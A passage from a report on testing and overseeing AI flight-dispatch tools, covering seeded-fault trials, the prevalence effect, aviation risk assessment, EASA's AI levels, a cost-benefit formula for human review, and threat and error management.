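The same standard makes little sense for noticing faults. Six of ten pilots rejected the bad route that the Testbed proposed automatically, and the physicians did worse. If dispatchers catch 60% of faults, they have practically no chance of catching 59 in a row. An estimate of the catch rate, with its margin of error, is more useful. Catching 58 of 96 faults would put the true rate between about 48% and 73%, given the correlation above. A regulator would still have to decide what rate is high enough, which depends on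 how often the tool is wrong and what else would stop the mistake.

### People miss what they rarely see

Even a well-run simulation will probably overstate the share of faults dispatchers catch at work. In the test, one plan in five is faulty, whereas a good tool might produce one faulty plan in a thousand. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

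The best evidence from real work comes from a Boston hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of everything the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

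The rarity of cancers in the clinic may not explain the whole gap, because the two settings also differed in other ways, and only one radiologist saw each case in the clinic. The exact cause matters little for designing a dispatch test, because either way the experts did much worse at their ordinary work than in a session they knew was an experiment.

Much rarer targets may be harder still. Players of a phone game about baggage screening found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of the rarest ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment with a similar result, in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Even with unreliable automation, they did worse than when they worked by hand.

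Dispatchers do more than search pictures. Software can highlight a wrong weight because it is a mismatch between two numbers, so the rarity of faults may matter less there than for a missing NOTAM. Measuring the effect of rarity in a simulator would be impractical because, at one fault per thousand flights, 59 faults would take 59,000 flights, or 2,950 shifts of 20 flights each.

### What airports do with false bombs

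Airport security tests screeners during their real work. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system reveals that the image was false, removes it and has the screener examine the bag again. If the screener misses it, the system records the miss.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these false images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The images appeared on 2.9% of bags. A screener needed to see about 100 before the score was reliable enough for a rough comparison between people. When a score affects someone's job, the researchers recommend a stricter standard, which took an average of 214 images.

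Screeners who found more false images were also more likely to find real prohibited items that people tried to carry through the checkpoint in covert tests. They found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the false images. Scores on false images rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the pictures. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that some false images look artificial. Seeded faults in dispatch could also look artificial if testers write them by hand instead of taking them from the tool's real mistakes.

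Inserted threats are also meant to keep screeners alert, but the evidence for that is mixed. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that newly trained screeners found more threats after a run of frequent ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had volunteers search for simulated tumours and raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. This increased both correct detections and false alarms compared with having two people read each image, and they did not recommend a clinical trial. Inserted faults are therefore better justified as a way to measure performance than to improve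 it.

### Could dispatch copy the practice?

At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a dispatcher with 20 flights would get a seeded fault about every second shift. Collecting 100 would take about 170 shifts, most of a year's work, so individual scores would arrive too late to be much use. But an office with 50 dispatchers on duty each day would collect 29 faults a day and could pass 299 in eleven days, so the airline would soon know from live testing how well the office as a whole catches faults.

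Safety is the harder problem because a false weight could end up in a real release, whereas an image of a knife can't be carried aboard. The Boston researchers dealt with this by giving the inserted cases invented names and blocking them from the official record. An airline could put fictional flights in the queue, which at half an hour each would take about 17 minutes of an average shift. But dispatchers know their schedules and would soon recognise a flight that doesn't exist.

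Altering a proposal for a real flight would be more realistic and would need several protections:

- The software keeps the correct version and cannot send a release while the seeded fault is in it.
- It reveals the fault when the dispatcher tries to sign, or earlier if time is getting short.
- It removes all seeded faults in bad weather or when the office is overloaded, and never places one in information about an aircraft already in the air.
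- Testers choose faults that would do little harm if the lock failed, such as a weight that is too high rather than too low.

These protections would also keep stormy evenings and the most dangerous faults out of the test, so simulation would have to cover them.

Two side effects would remain. A dispatcher who finds a real fault might take it for a test and pass it on without urgency, so dispatchers must be required to respond to both in the same way. And if the system confirms that a plan contains no seeded fault, the dispatcher may assume it has no faults at all. Buser and colleagues describe this risk for baggage. An airline could reasonably begin by replaying past flights away from live work, then move to real proposals only with its regulator's agreement.

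### Checks after the tool enters service

An override log should record what the tool proposed, the data it used, what the dispatcher did and how long that took. Reviewers can use the log to find a route that everyone refuses or overrides that finish too late, but not a fault that nobody noticed. If the share of rejected proposals falls from 30% to 10%, they can't tell from the log whether the tool has improved or dispatchers have stopped checking its proposals.

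To tell them apart, the airline can have a second dispatcher replan a random sample of accepted flights without seeing the tool's proposal. If 300 such checks turn up no serious fault, the true rate is probably below 1%. Alaska Airlines operates roughly 1,500 flights on a typical day, according to Rose, so a 1% rate would still mean serious faults in 15 flights a day.

An airline can test its fallback by running drills without the tool. One desk could work a shift by hand, first on a quiet day and later on a busy one, while a colleague stands by. The airline would count the flights the dispatcher completes, the late departures and the plans with mistakes, then compare the results with the assumptions in its contingency plan. The drills would also give dispatchers the manual practice that slowed skill loss in the flight-planning experiment described earlier.

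Updates complicate testing because they can change both the tool's mistakes and people's habits. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to retest, and whether updates or staff changes should trigger a retest. A workable rule for dispatch would be to rerun the tool-alone test after every update, since it takes little staff time, and to retest with dispatchers when an update introduces a different kind of mistake, changes the screen or makes the tool so accurate that people may stop checking it. A developer that retrains the tool on dispatchers' dismissals should release numbered versions so that the airline knows which one it has tested.

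### How aviation tests people now

Aircraft certification already involves a similar evaluation of cockpit equipment. The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* gives manufacturers guidance on designing and evaluating this equipment for the crews who will use it, including how to help them manage errors. The rule behind it requires the design to help pilots recover from mistakes because, as EASA explains, even well-trained pilots will make them with well-designed equipment.

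*Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), distinguishes two ways manufacturers put pilots through scenarios. Evaluations mostly take place during development, when the design can still change. Tests come near the end, with the authorities present, and count towards certification. GAMA also says that current guidance lacks detailed criteria for choosing representative pilots. Its earlier review (GAMA, 2023) of recommendations made after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents lists pilots' response times and assumptions about crews among the subjects that needed work. A dispatch test would repeat that weakness if it assumed that the dispatcher was alert and uninterrupted.

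Calculation cannot replace such trials. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues explain in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that aviation's standard safety analyses were developed around physical parts that break. Methods such as fault trees, which trace how component failures combine into an accident, are poor at representing people whose actions depend on one another and on a changing situation.

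New airlines face a more practical examination in proving tests, in which they operate flights to show the FAA that they can do so safely. US airline rules, as set out in the eCFR, apply to them during these tests, while they are still seeking a certificate. Under the FAA's *N 8900.435*, a notice on airline mergers, the merging airlines must plan how dispatch staff will train and qualify to release aircraft types they have not handled before. A new AI tool could warrant a similar demonstration, with seeded faults added. The FAA's *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016) guides existing airlines in evaluating their own operational control, and a yearly seeded-fault exercise would fit into that evaluation without a new kind of approval.

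### No published validation of a dispatch tool

A limited search found no published validation of an AI dispatch tool. Airlines and vendors may have run tests and kept the results private. The closest published experiment is the 1993 Testbed study of dispatchers by Layton and colleagues, which tested a much older kind of software.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, a 2026 preprint by Akhtar, a flight operations supervisor in Doha, calls for studies within a single airline that compare fuel accuracy, processing time and the share of risks identified before and after it adopts an AI tool. It also proposes following newly licensed dispatchers for several years to see whether they still develop expert judgement when software handles the routine flights. A before-and-after comparison would be cheaper than the test described here, but changes in weather,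 traffic and staffing from year to year could also affect the results. It would work better if the airline introduced the tool at some desks several months before the others.

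## How could a risk assessment decide how closely people are involved?

A risk assessment can set how closely people are involved by comparing the harm a person's review would prevent with the harm it would cause. The result will differ by function. For example, a dispatcher's time is better spent checking that the alternate airport is open than checking a route change that saves two minutes in clear weather.

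IFALDA offers no procedure for this assessment, but ICAO's general method for rating risks, the rules on reserve fuel and EASA's scale of AI levels already provide much of one. The procedure proposed below combines them for dispatch, which would be new.

### Hazard, severity and likelihood

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*, Doc 9859, sets out aviation's standard method for assessing risk. An airline identifies a hazard, a condition that could contribute to an accident or incident, and works out what outcome it could lead to. It then grades the outcome's severity from A (catastrophic) to E (negligible) and its likelihood from 5 (frequent) to 1 (extremely improbable). The two grades together determine whether the risk is intolerable, tolerable with mitigation, or acceptable as it stands.

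Suppose a tool that summarises NOTAMs could omit a runway closure at an alternate. An aircraft might then divert there with little fuel and be unable to land, an outcome rated severity A. If the airline thinks this is unlikely but possible, the likelihood is 3, and a risk of 3A is intolerable. The airline might then have dispatchers read the original notices for every alternate. If that lowers the likelihood to 2, very unlikely, the risk becomes tolerable, provided the airline keeps checking that dispatchers read them.

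The grades are mostly verbal, so two careful assessors can place the same hazard in different cells. The method also treats a dispatcher's check as lowering risk. It has no obvious way to account for good plans that a check might make worse, or for other flights the dispatcher neglects while checking.

A regulator would have to name a required result to make the assessment performance-based. A limit of 25 flights per dispatcher per shift would be a prescriptive rule, because it fixes the means. A performance-based rule might require that the number of serious planning mistakes reaching departure not rise after the airline adopts the tool. The airline could meet this rule with more staff, a better tool or a second program that checks the first. It would have to count mistakes before and after adopting the tool, though, so a small airline might reasonably prefer the flight limit.

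### What an airline must show before it may carry less fuel

Dispatchers already work with a rule that a risk assessment can change. Under the ICAO standard, contingency fuel, which covers surprises such as stronger headwinds, is 5% of the planned trip fuel, or enough for five minutes' holding if that is more. Annex 6 lets a country approve a smaller amount if the airline's risk assessment shows an equivalent level of safety, and ICAO's *Flight Planning and Fuel Management Manual*, Doc 9976, explains how to make that case.

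The EU has three fuel schemes. The details are in EASA Decision 2022/005/R, the same decision whose training provisions IFALDA welcomed.

| Scheme | What the airline shows | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | That it follows the standard calculation | Carry 5% contingency fuel |
| Basic with variations | For example, a suitable airport along the route, or records of actual fuel burn on that route | Carry 3%, or an amount calculated from those records |
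| Individual | Its present safety performance, its capability for operational control, and a risk assessment showing equivalent safety | Use its own method, if the authority approves |

A four-hour Boeing 737 flight that burns 90 pounds of fuel a minute needs 21,600 pounds of trip fuel. Reducing contingency fuel from 5% to 3% of trip fuel lowers it from 1,080 pounds to 648 pounds, so the aircraft carries 432 pounds less.

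For an individual scheme, an airline can measure the gap between planned and actual fuel burn, how often flights use all their contingency fuel, and how often they land with less than their final reserve. It must also show that ground staff and crews exchange the safety information they need. In return, it may carry less fuel.

A dispatch rule could follow this pattern. The airline would show how often the tool's plans contain serious mistakes and how many of those its dispatchers catch, and the regulator would then let dispatchers review fewer plans. Fuel gauges give a reading at the end of every flight, but a missed runway closure stays hidden unless someone needs the runway. The airline would therefore have to look for planning mistakes by auditing plans and by planting errors to see whether dispatchers catch them.

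The two kinds of permission can also conflict. If an airline carries less fuel because its dispatchers follow each flight closely, it shouldn't use an AI tool as a reason to follow flights less closely without justifying the lower fuel load again.

### EASA's AI levels

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) classifies systems by what the software does and how much authority the user keeps. The dispatch examples in this table are illustrations that do not come from EASA.

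| Level | What the software does | User's authority | Possible dispatch example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full | Summarises NOTAMs |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Proposes a route, as Flyways does |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Files a new route while the dispatcher checks each step |
| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks with the user | Partial | Divides a storm's reroutes with the dispatcher and reassigns them as it moves |
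| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when needed | Limited | Processes routine plans and calls a dispatcher for the rest |
| 3B | Decides and acts without a user | None | Plans flights with nobody on duty |

In a summary for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0 for software that analyses information but does not interact directly with users or contribute to decisions.

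A developer's duties grow with the AI level and with the harm a failure could cause. Some of the concept paper's objectives apply to every system it covers, and others only from Level 1B, 2A or 2B upwards. For the more critical systems, some objectives also need independent confirmation. EASA said it would at first refuse machine learning in the most critical aircraft and air traffic software, because experience was limited and some ways of showing compliance did not yet exist.

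A tool's AI level and its criticality are largely independent. A NOTAM summary only supplies information, so it belongs at Level 1A, but an omission could still leave an aircraft without a usable runway. A low AI level is therefore a poor reason to check a tool's output less.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for dispatch. At Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action. A dispatcher with 300 flights may formally have that ability, but if they open only the plans the software flags, the office is in practice working at Level 3A.

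EASA classifies a system at the highest level its full capabilities reach, and a developer in doubt should assume the higher level. The classification then stays fixed, but human engagement needs to be more flexible, since a dispatcher may have to approve every route during a storm and very few on a clear day.

EASA is still developing this framework. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness for Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the proposal allows "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, and that a second proposal in 2026 would apply the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, still described the agency as moving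 towards such requirements. EASA (2026) had by then released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, and taken comments until 12 August.

### Rating the functions of dispatch

An airline could apply both the ICAO method and EASA's levels and still not know how many plans its dispatchers should open. To find out, it could ask five questions about each function:

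- How bad is the worst realistic outcome if the tool is wrong?
- How long does a person have to act on the mistake?
- Can anyone undo it after the release goes out, or after take-off?
- How likely is someone further along, such as the captain, to notice it?
- How many flights would one fault affect?

The answers point to one of four levels of human engagement:

| Level of engagement | When it fits |
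|---|---|
| The person does the work | A mistake could be catastrophic, and either nobody has tested the tool in these conditions or checking its output takes as long as doing the work |
| The person approves each result | A mistake could be catastrophic, but a person has time to check the result properly |
| The person handles exceptions | A mistake would usually be moderate or reversible, or an independent check would catch it, and a reliable signal picks out the unusual cases |
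| The person audits samples | A mistake would do little harm, and people can correct it later |

Severity should set the starting level of human involvement, and the other ratings can then raise or lower it. Adding the ratings into one score would be a mistake, because four low-risk ratings could outweigh a catastrophic one. If the captain is very likely to catch a mistake independently, the dispatcher may need to check less. If one fault could affect every flight, somebody should check a few plans at the start of each shift and after each update, whatever the level of involvement.

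How finely the airline divides the work also affects the result. EASA warns developers not to split a system into small functions, because they might then assign it too high a level based on functions no user is meant to supervise. In dispatch, splitting could instead make the level too low. "Collect notices", "sort notices" and "display notices" each sound harmless, but together they determine whether the dispatcher learns of a closed runway. It would be better to rate the dispatcher's whole task of finding out whether the airport is usable.

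### NOTAMs, fuel and cruise routes

Applied to three functions, the questions give quite different answers:

| | NOTAM filtering | Fuel | Cruise route in good weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst realistic outcome | No usable runway at the alternate | Too little fuel to divert | A few wasted minutes and some fuel |
| Time to act | Until the aircraft needs the runway | Mostly before departure | Much of the flight |
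| Can anyone undo it? | Yes before departure, with difficulty later | Only before take-off | Usually |
| Would someone else notice? | Perhaps not, if the captain reads the same summary | Often, from the load sheet or gauges | Often, from radar or fuel checks |
| Flights affected by one fault | Possibly all | Possibly all, if the weights are wrong | Possibly many, with small effects |
| Starting level | Person does the critical part; audits the rest | Approves each result | Handles exceptions |

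**NOTAM filtering** needs two levels of human involvement. The dispatcher should read the original notices about runways, approaches and airport closures at the destination and alternates. The tool can sort the rest, and someone can audit a sample. If a flight has 100 notices, 15 of them critical, and each takes ten seconds to read, reading them all takes nearly 17 minutes, while reading only the critical ones takes two and a half.

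This saving is safe only if the critical notices are in that group. NOTAMs in the ICAO format carry a subject code, so a simple program could select the critical ones without a language model. It would miss a critical notice with the wrong code, which is one reason to audit the rest.

**Fuel planning** requires both arithmetic and judgement. A separate program can repeat the arithmetic far more reliably than a tired person can. The dispatcher should approve the inputs, such as the zero fuel weight, the alternate and the amount of extra fuel, and then check that the total is plausible. This approval must come early enough for ramp staff to act on it.

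Cruise-route choices could reasonably get less review in good weather, because a slightly inefficient route wastes money and the crew can ask for another. Near thunderstorms, a poor choice can lead to the outcome that made Case 3 of the Flight Planning Testbed dangerous, so the dispatcher should approve every route there. A storm warning from the weather office should trigger the switch to closer review. The tool's own confidence is a poor trigger because it can be high even when the forecast is wrong.

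A close precedent is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, described by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Collins and the FAA agreed on the evidence needed to approve it. They treated it as a low-criticality function because it only gives advice and the pilot always decides. The FAA prefers to start with uses like this and learn from them, whereas EASA has begun by writing general guidance.

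That reasoning can become circular. Suppose an airline rates a route tool as low-risk because a dispatcher checks every route, then uses the low rating to justify ending those checks, which removes the basis for the rating. The airline should first rate each function as if nobody would notice a mistake, then lower the rating only for checks that will remain.

EASA makes a similar distinction for tools that approved organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if people or other systems fully and independently verify its outputs, but it does if the organisation relies on those outputs without such verification. A dispatcher's glance at a finished route is unlikely to count as full and independent verification.

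The same questions give starting levels for the rest of IFALDA's list. These levels are judgements, and an airline with different routes or better evidence might choose different ones.

| Function | Starting level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring flights | Handles exceptions | Nobody can watch 20 flights continuously |
| Analysing forecasts | Approves each result | Fuel and alternates depend on them |
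| Wide-area hazards, such as volcanic ash | Does the work | They are rare and can affect many flights together |
| Finding suitable approaches | Approves each result | A wrong choice can make an alternate useless |
| Aircraft and runway performance | Approves each result | A mistake may appear only at take-off or landing |
| Crew duty limits | Handles exceptions | Most of it is arithmetic, and delays create the difficult cases |
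| Ground handling | Audits samples | Most mistakes cause delay |
| Weight and balance | Approves each result | A wrong weight also upsets the fuel plan |
| Air traffic flight plan and slots | Handles exceptions | Air traffic systems reject many faulty plans |

### When does a review do more good than harm?

These levels assume that a person's review helps. It usually will if mistakes are common or serious, but a reviewer can also spoil a sound plan. An airline can compare the two effects with a short calculation, using these quantities:

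- *p* is the chance that the tool's plan is unsafe.
- *h* is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an unsafe plan.
- *f* is the chance that the reviewer makes a sound plan worse.
- *S* is the harm from an unsafe plan.
- *S′* is the harm from a sound plan that the reviewer has made worse.

Without review, the expected harm per flight is *pS*. With review, some unsafe plans still get through and some sound ones get worse, so the expected harm is *p*(1 − *h*)*S* + (1 − *p*)*fS′*. Review therefore reduces harm when:

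*p* · *h* · *S* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *S′*

In a purely illustrative case, the reviewer catches 60% of unsafe plans (*h* = 0.6) and spoils 1% of sound ones (*f* = 0.01), and an unsafe plan does 100 times as much harm as a spoiled one (*S* = 100, *S′* = 1). Review then prevents as much harm as it causes when about 1 in 6,000 of the tool's plans is unsafe (*p* ≈ 1/6,000). It reduces overall harm if unsafe plans are more common than that and increases it if they are rarer.

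Review prevents about six times as much harm as it causes when one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, but causes about eight times as much as it prevents when only one in 50,000 is. At the lower rate, even a reviewer who is quite good at spotting mistakes has many chances to spoil one of the 49,999 sound plans.

The break-even point depends heavily on how harmful an unsafe plan is. If an unsafe plan is ten times as harmful as a spoiled one, review stops being worthwhile below about one unsafe plan in 600. If it is 10,000 times as harmful, review remains worthwhile down to one in 600,000. The closed runway is therefore worth checking for even when the tool is very reliable, while a slightly slow route soon stops being worth checking for as the tool becomes more reliable.

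*S′* also needs care, because most spoiled plans will only waste fuel, but a dispatcher may occasionally replace a safe route with a dangerous one. If one spoiled plan in 100 is as harmful as the tool's unsafe plans, the average *S′* roughly doubles, and the break-even point moves to about one in 3,000. Tests with seeded faults could provide estimates of *h* and *f*, and audits of the tool's plans could provide *p*.

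### Twenty flights or three hundred

A dispatcher may not have time for a review, even a worthwhile one. In an eight-hour shift, a dispatcher with 20 flights has an average of 24 minutes for each, including flight following and phone calls. IFALDA describes hundreds of flights per dispatcher. With 300, the average would be 1.6 minutes, and a four-minute fuel check on every flight would take 20 hours.

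A dispatcher who is short of time should prioritize the checks that prevent the most harm per minute. Suppose the tool makes an unsafe omission in the NOTAMs on one flight in 500, with *S* = 100, and the NOTAMs take three minutes to check. In clear weather, it picks a poor route on one flight in 100, with *S* = 2, and the route takes four minutes to check. With *h*, *f* and *S′* as before, each minute on the NOTAMs prevents about 70 times as much harm as a minute on the route, even though the tool makes five times as many mistakes with routes.

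One dispatcher could cope with 300 flights by concentrating on the ones the software flags, but only if it flags few of them. If it flags 5%, the dispatcher can spend 24 minutes on each of those 15 flights and still have two hours of an eight-hour shift for everything else. Difficult flights come in groups, though. On a stormy day the software might flag 30%, and 90 flights at 24 minutes each would take 36 hours, or four and a half shifts. An airline that staffs for an average day would then have too few dispatchers, and would need to bring in more or hold departures.

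The United States tried something similar with people instead of AI in the 1990s, when the FAA gave airlines more say over routes. Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999) describe the change in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*. The FAA moved from directing route choices to management by permission, in which dispatchers had to discuss their preferred routes with FAA traffic managers. It then moved to management by exception, in which the airlines chose their routes and the FAA intervened only where necessary.

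Airlines benefited from this last change, but less than they could have, because dispatchers now chose routes without good access to information about air traffic constraints. Dispatchers had learned about those constraints through the conversations needed to get permission, and management by exception removed many of those conversations. Smith and colleagues wanted the FAA and airlines to share the missing knowledge by other means, without going back to requiring permission.

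A dispatcher who approves each of an AI tool's plans also learns how the tool behaves. One who sees only the exceptions will learn how it handles difficult cases but not ordinary ones, and may not notice when its handling of ordinary cases changes. Regular audits would restore some of that knowledge.

The exceptions that flight-following software flags also need to include expected actions that have not happened. Smith and colleagues considered software that would alert a dispatcher to a significant change in a flight, and warned that dispatchers might rely on it too much. They were most concerned about dangers that arise because a crew has not acted. For example, if a crew flies on towards a storm without asking for a new route, there may be no message or change to trigger an alert.

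### Guessed probabilities, shared faults and incentives

A critic could fairly object that nobody knows *p*. By the 3/*n* rule used for override trials, showing that a tool produces fewer than one unsafe plan in 6,000 takes 18,000 plans without a serious fault. If an expert needs half an hour to check each plan, one person would need 9,000 hours, or between four and five years of work. A figure from one airline also may not apply at another because, as Lanzi and colleagues point out, an AI system's safety depends on the people, procedures and conditions around it.

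The calculation can still be useful, because the airline only has to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. If *p* is probably between one in 100 and one in 1,000, review is worthwhile across the whole range with the numbers above. If the range crosses the break-even point, the airline should keep reviewing plans until it has better evidence, which whoever wants to remove the check must provide. Lower-severity functions need much less evidence. A break-even point of one in 600 takes 1,800 clean checks instead of 18,000.

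A fault shared by many flights is harder to deal with. The calculation gives the same average whether one of 300 daily flights has a wrong weight every day or all 300 have one on a single day in every 300. The office can manage one wrong weight a day, but 300 at once could overwhelm it. So the airline also needs a limit on how many flights can leave before somebody finds such a fault.

A fault that affects every flight will appear in any sample of plans. If five dispatchers each check one plan, and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that at least one notices is about 99%. Their chances won't be fully independent if they all use the same misleading screen, so at least one should work from the original data. A new version of the tool could also start with ten flights before it plans 300.

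Sampling works much worse for scattered faults. Suppose one flight in 200 has a serious fault, the office plans 300 flights per shift, and a dispatcher audits ten of them. Even if the dispatcher catches every fault in those ten, it takes 20 shifts on average to find the first one, and by then about 30 faulty flights have left. Sampling alone therefore suits only functions where a mistake does little harm.

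Neither airlines nor dispatchers' associations should have the final say on a function's risk rating. An airline can employ fewer dispatchers if it rates a function as low-risk, so it has a reason to choose favourable numbers. The associations have a reason to want a high rating because it protects jobs. As with fuel schemes, the airline could prepare the case and the regulator could approve it after seeing the underlying data, including the plans that auditors found faulty. The regulator would find this difficult without people who understand both dispatch and machine learning.

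The airline should also decide in advance what would make it restore closer review. In its concept paper, EASA already expects developers to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their design assumptions still hold. For example, an airline might return to approving every plan if audits found more than two serious faults per 1,000 plans. If it chose the threshold after seeing the results, it could more easily justify a lenient one.

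### What changes as tools improve

As tools improve, *p* falls and the case for reviewing every plan weakens. People are also likely to catch a smaller share of mistakes as mistakes become rarer. Suppose a better tool reduces unsafe plans from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, while the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. The break-even point is now one unsafe plan in 3,000, so a review that used to reduce harm now increases it, although flights are still safer than before. Supporters of human oversight should accept this result if the numbers are sound, especially since AI is improving quickly.

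An airline can also make the review safer by having software check the dispatcher's replacement plan for fuel, weight and weather problems, so that fewer changes do harm. Cutting *f* from one in 100 to one in 1,000 lowers the break-even point from one in 3,000 to one in 30,000, which makes the review worthwhile again.

The reviewer could also be a second AI system. One with different data might catch more mistakes than a busy dispatcher, and the calculation works the same way for either reviewer. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of EASA's draft third issue, describes a similar idea called delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the monitoring. According to the same account, EASA is considering lowering the required assurance level by one step for AI that makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures.

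A tool's average reliability can hide differences between conditions. Suppose a tool produces one unsafe plan in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 near storms, and 5% of flights are near storms. The overall rate is about one in 1,700, which would justify reviewing every plan under the original numbers. But when the two groups are assessed separately, the clear-weather plans, which are 95% of the total, don't need routine review. The dispatcher can spend that time on the storm plans, where review prevents about 60 times as much harm as it causes.

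This calculation doesn't justify removing the override, because it covers only routine review, when the dispatcher knows nothing special about a flight. If a new forecast makes the dispatcher think there is an even chance that a route is unsafe, *p* for that flight is 0.5, however reliable the tool is on average. Acting on that evidence would prevent thousands of times as much harm as it would be likely to cause. An airline can therefore let dispatchers review fewer plans as its tools improve and still let them override any plan.

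## How does threat and error management apply to AI-assisted dispatch?

Threat and error management (TEM) lets an airline trace how a tool's mistake got past everyone who could have caught it. A wrong route or missing notice from the tool is best treated as a threat, meaning something the dispatcher did not cause but has to deal with. A dispatcher who misses it may be making an error, and the flight may then leave with a smaller safety margin than intended. TEM works well for a single flight, but it is not enough for software, because one fault can affect many flights at once.

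### From watching pilots to a framework

In the early 1990s, Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its three-day teamwork course for pilots changed what crews did on ordinary flights. University of Texas researchers, led by the psychologist Robert Helmreich and partly funded by the FAA, put trained observers in the cockpit. They watched 480 flights, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005).

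These early observers recorded how well pilots worked together but little about the problems the pilots faced. Skipping a checklist item on a quiet morning is different from skipping it because a controller has just changed the runway. So the researchers, working with Continental Airlines, began to record outside problems as well as mistakes. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) dates the first full audit of this kind to 1996, while the FAA dates the work to 1997.

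Merritt and Klinect compare TEM to defensive driving, which teaches motorists to expect trouble rather than to change gear. Across 4,532 observed flights, crews met an average of about four threats and made about three errors per flight. They handled roughly nine threats in ten without making an error as a result, but about 45% of their errors went unnoticed or got no response.

The framework has four main terms. The definitions here adapt those for pilots, and the examples are illustrations:

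| Term | Meaning | Dispatch example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An event, or someone else's error, that the dispatcher did not cause and has to manage | Load planners send a wrong weight |
| Error | Something the dispatcher does or omits that departs from what they or the airline intended | The dispatcher plans fuel with an old weight |
| Undesired state | A condition that follows from the error and clearly reduces safety | The aircraft takes off with too little fuel to reach its alternate |
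| Countermeasure | Anything that helps people anticipate, notice or recover from trouble | Software compares the old weight with the new one |

For pilots, an undesired state concerns the aircraft's position, speed, attitude or configuration. In *Adaptation of Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) to Dispatch Operations (DOSA)*, Khoshkhoo (2017) extends the idea to incorrect data or information. A release with the wrong fuel figure then counts as an undesired state while the aircraft is still at the gate, when the figure is easiest to correct.

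Whether something counts as a threat or an error also depends on the person's role. Merritt and Klinect give a dispatcher's wrong fuel figure as an example of a threat to pilots. For the dispatcher, the same figure is an error.

### What the training guidance asks for

ICAO's *Manual on Flight Operations Officers/Flight Dispatchers Competency-based Training and Assessment (Doc 10106)* (2021) sets out training in which dispatchers show that they can do the job. Earlier courses used a 1998 manual. The training provider JAA TO explains that the new manual covers skills and attitude as well as knowledge, which instructors test by examination. If this approach were applied to AI, trainees would have to find the fault in a tool's output, which is harder than explaining in an examination that tools have faults.

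The Government of Canada (2021) manual includes TEM in the competency check that dispatchers must pass. It has a four-point scale, from 4 for no deviation from the standard to 1 for a critical deviation.

The FAA's *Dispatch Resource Management Training* (2005), which the agency still lists as active, never uses the term TEM but covers many of the same ideas. It gives guidance on training that US rules require for dispatchers of scheduled flights. Since nobody can prevent every error, the FAA wants this training to cover how to detect errors and recover from them. It also wants dispatchers to learn to seek information, brief the next shift clearly and argue for the course they consider safest, even if that causes conflict.

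The FAA adds that the captain "makes the final call". Under joint authority, though, the captain still needs the dispatcher's signature to leave.

Although the FAA mentions dealing with automated systems, its advice on disagreement is about disagreement between people. A captain who disputes a fuel figure can explain why, while a route tool may offer only a score. An airline could train dispatchers to question these tools through the role-playing exercises the FAA already recommends. For instance, a trainer could give the dispatcher a fluent but wrong AI-written summary and have someone play a captain who has read it and wants to leave on time.

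### Is a tool's mistake a threat or an error?

By Merritt and Klinect's definitions, an AI tool's wrong output is usually a threat, since it arises outside the dispatcher's influence and somebody has to deal with it. They also classify load sheet errors and automation malfunctions as threats for pilots. But if a dispatcher enters the wrong weight and the tool then proposes too little fuel, the dispatcher made the error, even though the tool produced the figure.

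There is also a reasonable case for classing an AI's mistakes as errors rather than threats. When a first officer selects the wrong altitude, observers record a crew error, because the two pilots are a team and should check each other. Some developers now design AI as a teammate. If software plans a flight, files the plan and passes the difficult parts to a dispatcher, its mistakes are hard to treat as outside events like fog.

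The choice affects what the airline does next:

| | If it is a threat from outside | If it is an error inside the team |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Dispatchers learn where the tool tends to fail and check there | Dispatchers practise dividing work with the tool and challenging it |
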